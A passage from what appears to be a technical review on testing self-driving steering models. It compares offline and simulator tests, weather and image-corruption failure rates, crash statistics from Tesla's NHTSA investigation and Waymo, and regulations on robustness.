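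Virtual KITTI is synthetic, so this comparison shows only how closely two kinds of synthetic fog match. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that gains in simulation may not translate directly to real roads.

### What a test in real weather needs

None of the steering tests described so far measured violations on recordings of real rain, snow or fog. Researchers who had real pictures of bad weather used them to train image generators, and DeepRoad also used them to try out its validity check.

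Frames from an online video are not enough for a metamorphic test of steering. They come without a sunny picture of the same spot, so the tester can't check whether the model's steering angle stayed the same. They also come without a record of the driver's steering. A direct test would require driving the same route in sun and in rain with the same camera, recording the steering angle both times, and matching the pictures by position. The tester could then run each model on sunny, really rainy and synthetically rainy pictures of every spot and compare the violation rates.

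A useful comparison also needs many models. Tian and colleagues tested three, as did Zhang and colleagues. With three models, two unrelated rankings agree by chance one time in six, so it would mean little if ranking the models by violations in synthetic rain gave the same order as ranking them by performance in real rain.

Real recordings would mainly help check average-case rates. A few dozen hours of driving in the rain can show how often a model fails in typical rain, if the recordings cover different roads and times of day. They will probably miss the rare combinations that a worst-case search looks for, such as a low sun on a wet road during a heavy shower. To check the worst case, a tester could take some of the conditions that the search found and try to recreate them on a test track.

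## Do errors on single images predict whether the car leaves its lane?

Errors on single images only partly predict whether the car leaves its lane. When Ul Haq and colleagues let three steering models drive in a simulator, nearly every scenario with large errors on recorded images ended with the car far from the center of its lane, but so did most scenarios with small errors. Almost all the violation rates in the previous sections come from offline testing, in which the images are fixed before the test. In online testing the model steers the car, so each output changes the next image.

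### How small errors add up

A rough calculation shows why the order and direction of errors matter. Take a car with 2.7 meters between its axles, driving at 30 km/h with a camera that records 20 frames per second. If the front wheels point 1 degree too far to the left for one frame, the car turns by 0.15 degrees, which hardly matters. But the car keeps its new heading, and the next error adds to it. While the error lasts, the car moves sideways by about

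d = δ × v² × t² / (2L)

where δ is the wheel error in radians, v the speed, t the time and L the distance between the axles. After 2.7 seconds, an error of 1 degree gives very different results depending on its direction in each frame:

| Direction of the 1-degree error | Distance from the intended path |
|---|---|
| Always the same side | 1.6 meters |
| A random side in each frame | Typically 0.3 meters |
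| Left and right in turn | 3 centimeters |

The average absolute error is 1 degree in all three rows, so an offline test could not distinguish them. The calculation assumes that the model never corrects its course. A real model may steer back as the lane shifts in the image, if its training included images from off-center positions. Otherwise, the images become less like the training images as the car drifts, and the errors may grow.

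Ul Haq and colleagues show one drive in which the model's error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 meters from the center of the lane.

### Ninety scenarios, tested both ways

Ul Haq and colleagues connected Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda to PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as road type, speed, weather and the presence of buildings, and generated 90 scenarios that together cover every pair of attribute values.

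In the offline test, the simulator supplied the images and the correct steering angles, and the model failed if its average error over the scenario was 2.5 degrees or more. In the online test, the model steered through the same scenario and failed if the car strayed more than about one meter from the center of the lane.

| Model | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Verdicts differ |
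|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60% |

The two drives that failed only offline were borderline, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car would have strayed too far on a longer road.

An offline failure was followed by an online failure in 74 of 76 cases. That sounds like a reliable warning, but the models failed online in 83% of all cases anyway. An offline pass was almost uninformative, since 77% of the drives that passed offline still failed online. (The 83% says little about ordinary roads. The scenarios weight unusual conditions as heavily as common ones, and the models had learned from real video of sunny weather.)

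The offline tolerance explains part of the disagreement. To match it to the online limit, Ul Haq and colleagues calculated the steering error that takes a car one meter off center in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. They got 2.5 degrees, which is right for a car that drives in a straight line at that angle to the lane. But the models output the angle of the front wheels, and a car whose wheels stay 2.5 degrees off follows a curve. By the formula above, it would be 4 meters off center after 2.7 seconds, and an error of 0.6 degrees would be enough for one meter. The offline test was therefore about four times as lenient as the online test. Ul Haq and colleagues report that many disagreements remained with a tolerance of 1.25 degrees, but that is still about twice the tolerance that would match the online limit.

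They also looked for conditions under which the offline test alone would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when the offline and simulation results would agree was right 71% of the time. It applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement beside them. The rules differed from model to model, and the most accurate one predicted that Autumn's two results would differ on curved roads, which they did in 95% of those scenarios.

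### Do simulated images produce the same errors as real ones?

A simulator is useful for this comparison only if the models react to its images much as they do to real ones. To check this, Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 sunny scenarios and found, for 92 of them, a stretch of the Udacity test video with similar steering angles. They then compared each model's average error on the simulated and the real images:

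| Model | Average difference between the two errors | Pairs that differ by less than 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7 degrees | 95.6% |
| Komanda | 0.6 degrees | 96.7% |
| Chauffeur | 2.0 degrees | 66.3% |

They conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute. This is generous for Chauffeur, because the 2.0-degree difference is larger than its average error on the real test video (1.4 degrees). Whenever Chauffeur's errors on real and simulated images differed by more than 2.5 degrees, the error on the simulated image was larger. Some of its online failures may therefore come from how the simulated images look and not from driving.

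### A replication that disagrees

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the first version of this work, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019). They had three objections to it:

- It matched real and simulated drives by steering angle, although the images could look quite different.
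- It took the correct angles from the simulator's autopilot, which stays on the road. A steering model that is about to fail sees other images, for which those angles are not the right answers.
- It averaged the error over the whole scenario, which can hide a short burst of large errors.

A hypothetical example illustrates the third objection. If a model errs by 6 degrees for two seconds and by 0.5 degrees for the other 58 seconds of a minute, its average error is about 0.7 degrees. The model comfortably passes the offline test, but the car may still crash.

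Stocco and colleagues instead looked only at the images the model saw just before a failure. For each image, they took the correct angle from the label of the most similar training image. With these changes, offline and online verdicts mostly agreed, both in a simulator and on a small physical car. Errors accumulated in most of the image sequences that led to a failure.

So single-image errors do contain information about whether the car will leave its lane, if the tester measures them on the images just before a failure. But those images come from the model's own drive, and nobody can identify them until the car has failed. The method is therefore good for explaining a failure, but it doesn't make predicting one from recorded video any easier. A metamorphic test on the Udacity video has the same limitation as the original study, because its images come from a human driver who stayed in the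 lane.

### Which offline errors go with good driving?

Ul Haq and colleagues compared scenarios, but a tester may also want to know which of several models drives best. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved each at several stages of training. They scored every saved version offline, then let it drive 25 trips in a town and weather it had not seen before. The table shows how strongly each offline score correlated with the share of trips completed, among the half of the versions with the better offline scores. A value of 1 would mean a perfect correlation.

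| Offline score | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, recordings with deliberate steering disturbances | 0.54 |
| Squared error, front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of images with the wrong choice among left, straight and right | 0.65 |
| Share of images with an error above a fraction of the correct angle | 0.64 |

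Two models can have nearly the same error on single images and drive very differently. In the new town, one pair had squared errors of 0.0065 and 0.0066 but completed 36% and 56% of the trips. In another pair with similar predictions, one model completed most of the trips and the other crashed on every one. The crashes usually happened because the model turned at the wrong moment.

The last two rows of the table mildly favor metamorphic testing, because a violation rate also counts the images on which an error exceeds a threshold. The side cameras show the road as it would look from a car pointing the wrong way, so the score measures whether the model can recover. The gain from using them suggests a better metamorphic relation, which would test the same ability by requiring a corrected steering angle after a sideways shift.

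Codevilla and colleagues also tried to measure how errors accumulate by summing the signed errors over successive frames, weighted by speed. To their surprise, this didn't improve the correlation. One reason may be that the recorded images still follow the expert's path, so the sum leaves out the corrections and new mistakes the model would make once the car drifted.

These correlations were lower on harder routes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 versions of a more modern driving model on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometers. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. The two threshold scores from the bottom of the table correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56.

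Aich and colleagues got the best correlation, 0.69, by giving more weight to errors on images where the model was unsure. They measured uncertainty by how much the output varied when they ran the same image several times with random parts of the network switched off. On a remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, though, the plain average error of the steering and speed commands tracked the driving score better than the weighted one. Many of the 82 versions were also artificially weakened copies of the same networks, and a wide range of quality tends to raise a correlation.

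### Which failure rate matters when a condition lasts?

Fog lasts for thousands of frames, so a model that steers too far left in one foggy frame will probably do the same in the next. Suppose two models are tested on the same 30 seconds of foggy driving at 20 frames per second, and each breaks the relation on 60 of the 600 frames. Both have a fixed-setting rate of 10%, but the first model's violations are single frames scattered over the drive, while the second's form one three-second run, all to the left.

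A wheel error of 2.5 degrees in a single frame turns the car by 0.4 degrees, which later frames can correct. The same error held for three seconds moves the car 5 meters sideways. A model with scattered single-frame errors can therefore have the same failure rate as a model whose errors persist to one side, but probably only the second leaves its lane. A tester who keeps the frames in order and records the sign of each change can report the longest run of violations to one side without extra computation. None of the published steering rates described so far includes this figure.

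The worst-setting rate, which matches a drive in constant weather, is the most relevant of the four rates to whether some weather makes the car fail. But it measures the share of frames with violations, not the share of drives that fail. At a rate of 60%, the car may fail on every drive in that weather, or on few of them if the violations alternate between left and right.

An average-case failure rate combines conditions that would not occur together in a single drive. For example, a 2% rate over 50 equally common fog densities could mean that the model fails on every frame at one density, and a car in that fog would almost certainly leave the road. It could also mean that the model fails on 2% of the frames at each density, scattered along the road, and that the car stays in its lane in any fog.

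The per-image worst-case rate is the least like an actual drive, because it allows a new setting for every frame. If each frame fails at exactly one of 20 brightness levels, and the failures are spread evenly across those levels, the per-image worst-case rate is 100%, but the model would fail on only one frame in 20 during a drive at any constant brightness. Some disturbances do change this fast, such as sunlight through trees or a wiper crossing the glass, but they don't take the most damaging value in every frame.

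Even a per-image worst-case failure rate of zero does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. A model that steers 2 degrees too far left in fog never exceeds a tolerance of 2.5 degrees. But by the formula above, this constant error would move the car more than 3 meters sideways in 2.7 seconds if the model didn't correct it.

### Image damage on a car that drives

Applying a corruption while the model steers is the most direct way to learn how it affects driving. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did this with a 1:16-scale car on an 11-meter indoor track and with a simulated copy of both. They trained three designs, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, separately for each environment. All six trained models then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

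Next, software altered every camera image on its way to the model. There were 19 kinds of corruption, including those of ImageNet-C, at five strengths each, and each lap kept one kind at one strength from start to finish. The table pools the three designs and gives the share of laps on which the car left the track at least once:

| Change to the images | Laps in each environment | Simulator | Physical car |
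|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 75 | 72% | 83% |
| Fog, frost, snow or rain | 60 | 93% | 88% |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 60% | 84% |
| Compression, pixelation or warping | 45 | 33% | 22% |
| All corruptions | 285 | 69% | 72% |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 89% | 61% |

The corruption figures are average-case rates that weight every kind and strength equally, but they count laps instead of images, which makes them much easier to interpret than a share of steering angles. They still don't reflect how often such conditions occur, and the car drove only one lap for each combination of kind and strength, on one track at walking pace.

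Total failures under corruptions were similar in the two environments, but failures on the physical car were more severe. It left the track and could not return on 67% of the laps, compared with 53% in the simulator. Changes in light also caused many more failures on the physical car.

The adversarial row comes closest to a worst case. For these laps, an algorithm computed a pattern in advance to make the model steer wrongly, and the software added the same pattern to successive frames. DAVE-2 left the track on all 12 laps in both environments. Chauffeur failed on 8 of 12 laps in the simulator and on none with the physical car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images disturb the pattern because they are noisier and more varied than simulated ones. If so, a finely tuned worst case found in a simulator overstates the danger to a real car, while ordinary corruption tests in a simulator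 can understate it.

On undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering angles in the simulator and the physical environment were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the track differed. The physical car drove less smoothly, perhaps because its steering reacts with a delay that the simulator lacks. Similar distributions of steering angles therefore don't guarantee similar paths.

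### Metamorphic checks while driving

A metamorphic relation can also serve as a warning signal during the drive. In *MARMOT* (2023), Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues check each camera image as it arrives:

1. The program makes an altered copy of the current image.
2. The model computes a steering angle for both, and only the angle for the original goes to the wheels.
3. The difference between the expected and the actual angle for the copy becomes a score.
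4. A filter combines the scores of the last few frames, and an alarm goes off if the result exceeds a threshold.

They use five relations. Darkening the image, raising its contrast, adding noise or blurring it should leave the steering angle nearly unchanged. Mirroring the image should reverse the angle, because a left bend becomes a right bend.

The filter adds the latest score, half of the one before, a third of the one before that, and so on. A single bad frame therefore adds at most its own score. If the same score persists for ten frames and the filter covers all ten, the total is 2.9 times that score. The filter thus responds most to lasting violations, the kind that can carry a car out of its lane.

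On a small physical vehicle, the method detected up to 65% of anomalies from outside the model, such as fog, and up to 100% of those from inside it, such as a network trained on wrong labels. In a simulator, it detected up to 54% and 88%, respectively. These rates depend on the alarm threshold, which Ayerdi and colleagues set in proportion to the highest score in the training data.

This use of the relations is less demanding than offline testing because the alteration is mild and doesn't have to resemble any weather. It only has to reveal that the model's output is unstable on the current image. The 2025 digital-twin framework, whose snow relation raised an alarm in 72% of crash cases, relies on the same link between instability and failure. Neither system raises an alarm when the model is stable but wrong.

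### What the rest of the car can absorb

The contest models steer on their own, but many self-driving systems split the task among modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. In such a system, a perception error may not affect the steering. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of a car that relies mainly on laser distance sensors, in which a fault in the camera data may have no effect. But if perception mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and the planner follows a rule to drive through shadows, the car hits the pedestrian even though every later module works as designed.

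Shin, who also worked on the studies by Ul Haq and colleagues, proposes inserting faults into the messages between modules for a set time, for example by hiding an obstacle between seconds two and three of a drive. The test would separate faults that only change the steering from faults that cause an unsafe outcome. Shin reports no experiments, but the distinction also applies to steering tests, where an offline violation shows at most that a condition changes the steering command.

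### Online verdicts also vary

One weakness of online testing is that its results can depend on the simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. The fast one gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles instead of sensor data. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and in 62.3% for the planning program FrenetiX. Nearly all the agreement was on safe drives, since only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators.

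The paper states that the fast simulator misses real failures more often than it reports false ones, but the precision and recall figures in one of its footnotes imply the reverse. Misses are still common. In a separate check, Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in an emergency-braking test with Autoware Mini and 16% failed with FrenetiX. This type of fast simulator has no camera images, so it can't be used to test the effect of fog on them.

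A drive without a failure may still have come close to one. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for such near misses. It reruns the few seconds around each one with a small change to the nearest road user, such as a different vehicle model or steering angle. In 34,416 simulations, Foresee exposed up to 6.74% additional failures, 2.3 times as many as a version that judged the risk at random.

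Foresee alters traffic rather than camera images, but the same idea would suit steering tests. A tester could record how close the car came to the lane edge in each foggy drive, then rerun the closest drives with slightly thicker fog. This would be a worst-case search over lasting conditions, and it would count lane departures as failures instead of changes in steering angle.

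## What can either failure rate say about accidents on public roads?

Neither an average-case nor a worst-case failure rate is enough to estimate an accident rate. We would also need to know how often each condition occurs, how long the errors last, whether the driver or the rest of the car corrects them, and how bad the remaining crashes are. Tests on recorded images provide almost none of this information. Crash statistics from public roads count accidents but rarely include how many miles the cars drove in fog.

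### From violations to injuries

Suppose a steering model breaks the metamorphic relation on 20% of foggy images and 1% of clear ones, and fog makes up 1% of its driving (invented numbers). A tester who simply averages the two conditions gets 10.5%. Weighting each condition by its exposure, the share of driving in which it occurs, gives

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.19%

The unweighted mean is almost nine times as high. Exposure also differs between drivers. For a commuter who drives in fog on a third of all trips, the weighted rate is 7.3%.

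Even 1.19% can't be read as a crash rate. At 30 miles per hour and 20 frames per second, the camera takes 2,400 pictures per mile, so the model would violate the relation about 29 times per mile. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American areas, estimates that human drivers there are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. For the model to match that rate, no more than one in 7.6 million violations could end in an injury crash.

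What happens between the violation and the injury matters more than the violation rate itself. To continue the example, suppose that violations in clear weather are single frames, which hardly move the car, while those in fog come in runs of 40 frames, or two seconds. The driver or another part of the system corrects all but one run in 1,000, and one in 100 of the uncorrected runs injures someone. Over a million miles, this gives:

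| | Fog | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Violations | 4.8 million | 23.8 million |
| Runs of two seconds | 120,000 | 0 |
| Runs that nobody corrects | 120 | 0 |
| Injury crashes | 1.2 | 0 |

Clear weather accounts for 83% of the violations but none of the injuries. The number of injury crashes also depends on quantities that the image test can't provide. If drivers corrected only 99 runs in 100, there would be 12 injury crashes instead of 1.2, but the violation rate would be the same.

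A worst-case rate can only provide an upper limit on the exposure-weighted rate, because it ignores how often the worst setting occurs. If the per-image worst-case rate in fog were 60%, the exposure-weighted rate would be at most 1.59%, whichever fog densities the car meets within the searched range.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a model passes n tests without a failure. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance is 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, it takes about 300 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, and about 3 million to show a rate below one in a million.

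Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent tests. Udacity's 5,614 test images cover less than five minutes of driving. If a model passed on all of them and each counted as a separate test, the formula would put its failure rate below 0.05%. If only one frame every five seconds counts as a new test, 56 tests remain and the limit rises to about 5%. Weather makes the problem worse, because a drive through one bank of fog samples only one kind of fog, however many frames the camera takes.

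The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If a thousand random fog patterns on one image cause no failures, the formula puts the failure rate for such patterns below 0.3%. An untested pattern could still cause a failure, so the formula limits the average-case rate but not the worst case.

### When is a worst-case rate the better evidence?

A developer who wants to find and fix faults should look for the worst case, as Pei and colleagues did with VeriVis. Random tests can miss many of these faults, as Li and colleagues showed with the rain they found by search.

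The worst case also matters if someone attacks the car, because an attacker can choose an input even if it would rarely occur by chance.

Large fleets provide another reason to test rare conditions before release, because they meet such conditions often. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety agency to Tesla, quotes a post in which the company says its global fleet covers half a million miles, the distance a person might drive in 50 years, every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, the fleet drives about 200 million miles a day, so it would meet a condition that arises once in 100 million miles about twice a day. This mileage doesn't support the post's conclusion that Tesla's driver-assistance system can react safely to any strange scenario, no matter how rare, because a system can meet a rare condition and still handle it badly.

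### When is an average-case rate the better evidence?

Expected harm is an average, so estimating how many people a system will injure requires failure rates weighted by exposure. Robey and colleagues object to worst-case measures because a few rare changes can determine the whole result. Average-case rates are also better for comparing systems. If two models both have per-image worst-case rates near 100%, those rates can't show which is safer, even if one fails a hundred times as often in ordinary rain.

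Waymo applies the expected-harm argument to whole vehicles. It cites a modeling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers benefits more people than waiting years for a much safer system. By this reasoning, a car that halves the total number of crashes is worth releasing even if it drives worse than people do in fog.

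The weakness of the argument is that it averages the risk over everybody, which would hide the higher risk to people on foggy roads. Waymo bases its decision to release a version on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and uses crash rates afterwards to check that decision.

### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

The official evidence closest to the fog tests concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that controls the car under the driver's supervision and relies only on cameras to detect the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD in October 2024 because of crashes in poor visibility. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA had identified nine such crashes by March 18, 2026, including one that killed a person and another that injured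 a person.

On that day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. This is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to notice when its cameras can't see properly and doesn't warn the driver in time, not that it outputs a wrong steering angle. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's files contained further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

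In the invented example's terms, the step that failed is recovery. The driver is supposed to correct the system's errors, but NHTSA writes that drivers may not have known FSD was impaired or that they had to step in. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A test that measures only steering angles can't find a missing warning. DeepRoad's validity check, which rejects images unlike the training data, is much closer to what NHTSA is asking about.

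The conditions in NHTSA's case don't match the usual tests well either. In its letter, NHTSA excludes conditions that the car can clear, such as ordinary rain, which the wipers handle. Sun glare and airborne dust are central to the case, but neither is among the nine transformations that Tian and colleagues used. Their brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, whereas a low sun washes out one part of the picture.

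Nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate without the number of miles driven. The count may also be incomplete, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA has now asked for monthly mileage since July 2024 by driving mode and vehicle model. With these figures, the agency could calculate crashes per mile with FSD, but not per mile in fog, because it didn't ask for mileage by weather.

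Tesla's answers to other parts of the letter would provide better evidence on fog. NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the fog density or visibility range if Tesla knows it. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the software that detects poor visibility.

According to Tesla's own analysis, a newer version of that software might have affected three of the nine crashes. The case was still open on August 6, 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the letter's 24 questions.

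Tesla's own comparisons between FSD and human drivers don't fill the gap. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the company's safety statistics misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation. Some serious failures also have nothing to do with steering. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two deaths in crashes where a Tesla with driver assistance engaged was stopped in a traffic lane. Tesla redacted the reasons from the crash reports.

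### Driverless taxis and the missing weather data

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash rates for cars without a driver. Through June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, on the same kinds of roads and without freeways:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
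|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo did the calculation itself, but it used crash reports that it must submit to NHTSA, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. It counted about 3 serious crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

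These are average-case rates for whole cars, with exposure built in, because each condition counts as often as the taxis met it. They are also the kind of evidence to which the 3/n bound applies, with miles in place of tests. Waymo had no crash with a serious injury in three of its areas, which it reports as a reduction of 100% in each. The bound shows how different the evidence is:

| Area | Miles driven | Upper limit on Waymo's rate (3/n), per million miles | Human rate, per million miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers |
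|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

Waymo's rate is clearly below the human rate in Los Angeles, but only just below it in Austin. The Atlanta record is compatible with a rate above the human one, and human drivers would cover the same distance without a serious crash about 15% of the time.

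Deaths are even rarer. The American average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately.

None of Waymo's published rates separates fog, rain or glare from clear weather. Waymo says its comparison by location accounts for many differences in driving conditions, but not all. The main obstacle is that the public data on human mileage are annual averages, which don't show, for example, how far people drove at night. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures provide no evidence about driving in it. Quartz (2026) reports that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

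An overall crash rate can hide a serious weakness in a rare condition. If fog made up 1% of the miles and the taxis crashed ten times as often in fog as in clear weather, their total crash rate would be only 9% higher than if fog made no difference. Measuring the rate in fog separately would take a lot of data. One percent of 271.3 million miles is 2.7 million, and human drivers would have 0.6 serious crashes over that distance at their ordinary rate, so even a record of no serious crashes would prove very little. Counting all injury crashes would be more useful, because human drivers would have about ten.

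These results also can't show whether a steering model is safe in fog. Unlike a camera-only network that outputs a steering angle, Waymo's cars combine several kinds of sensors and can get information from remote staff in difficult situations.

### What one carmaker tests

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at an established carmaker what they find difficult about testing automated driving and what they think of the research. The practitioners listed 12 open questions. They gave the highest ratings to two about end-to-end systems, which, like the contest models, go from sensor data to driving commands without separate modules. These two questions were how such a design changes testing and how to argue that the testing is complete.

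Academic work on these systems focuses mostly on finding bad cases and offers little help in judging how much risk remains. Song and colleagues selected 17 papers from more than 1,300. Sixteen propose ways to generate critical scenarios, meaning unusually difficult or dangerous ones, and only one deals with completeness.

The practitioners liked many of the searches, but only if the scenarios were realistic. They doubted the value of a method that adds one pattern of pixel changes to a series of video frames, because they couldn't tell whether a real camera would ever record anything like it. They also found the scenarios from the many-objective search, which can change weather and traffic at every time step, hard to interpret. But they considered an adversarial pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt highly relevant, because in their own work the color of a person's clothes had sometimes caused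 the system to miss the person. The attack exposed a weakness that also causes failures without an attack.

The practitioners valued tests at the limit of what is physically possible, such as one where a merging car leaves just enough room to brake. A failure on such a test can't be due to an impossible task, whereas a model tested on foggy images may fail because the fog makes them unreadable. The practitioners also gave some support to a metamorphic method that compares two versions of a driving system to find changes that make the newer one worse. They thought it could help them test updates.

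The company already uses methods similar to subset simulation, which estimates the probability of rare failures. Suppose one scenario in a million ends in a crash. Random simulation would need millions of runs to see a few crashes. Subset simulation instead works in rounds:

1. It draws ordinary scenarios from a distribution learned from real traffic and keeps the riskiest tenth.
2. It generates new scenarios near those, still in proportion to how likely they are in real traffic.
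3. It again keeps the riskiest tenth, and repeats this until the remaining scenarios are crashes.

After six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the power 6, or one in a million, and at 1,000 runs per round this would take 6,000 runs. The method searches for failures as a worst-case search does, but it also estimates how likely they are, so the result is an average-case rate. The method isn't specific to traffic, and a tester with realistic data on fog could use it for steering. Its main weakness, as the practitioners pointed out, is that real scenarios have very many parameters.

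There was no settled answer to how much testing is enough. Song and colleagues list as open questions how to set a coverage target, how much coverage is achievable, how to measure it, and how it relates to safety.

### What rules ask developers to show

Rules for automated driving don't set a permitted violation rate, but they call for both worst-case and average-case evidence. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't see through fog. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then search for unknown hazards, reduce the known ones, and have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A worst-case search is suited to finding unknown hazards, while the argument about remaining risk needs data on how often cars encounter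 hazardous scenarios.

UN Regulation 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. While active, such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, judged by the standard of a competent and careful human driver. This resembles a worst-case requirement over a limited set of situations, since a crash that no careful driver could have avoided doesn't count against the system.

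UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems such as FSD, in which the driver remains responsible. It requires the manufacturer to describe the system's limits and keep the driver engaged, the points at issue in NHTSA's investigation. But outsiders can't always check the evidence. Popa reports that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act has separate requirements for ordinary disturbances and attacks. High-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A paragraph on cybersecurity also requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate them, including inputs designed to make a model fail. Fog that happens to confuse a steering model falls under the first requirement, and a sticker made to confuse it falls under the second.

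The Act doesn't apply Article 15 directly to cars, which remain under the EU's vehicle approval law. The European Commission only has to take such requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The separation is still useful for testing steering models, because Ford and colleagues found that training image classifiers against attacks can make them worse in fog.
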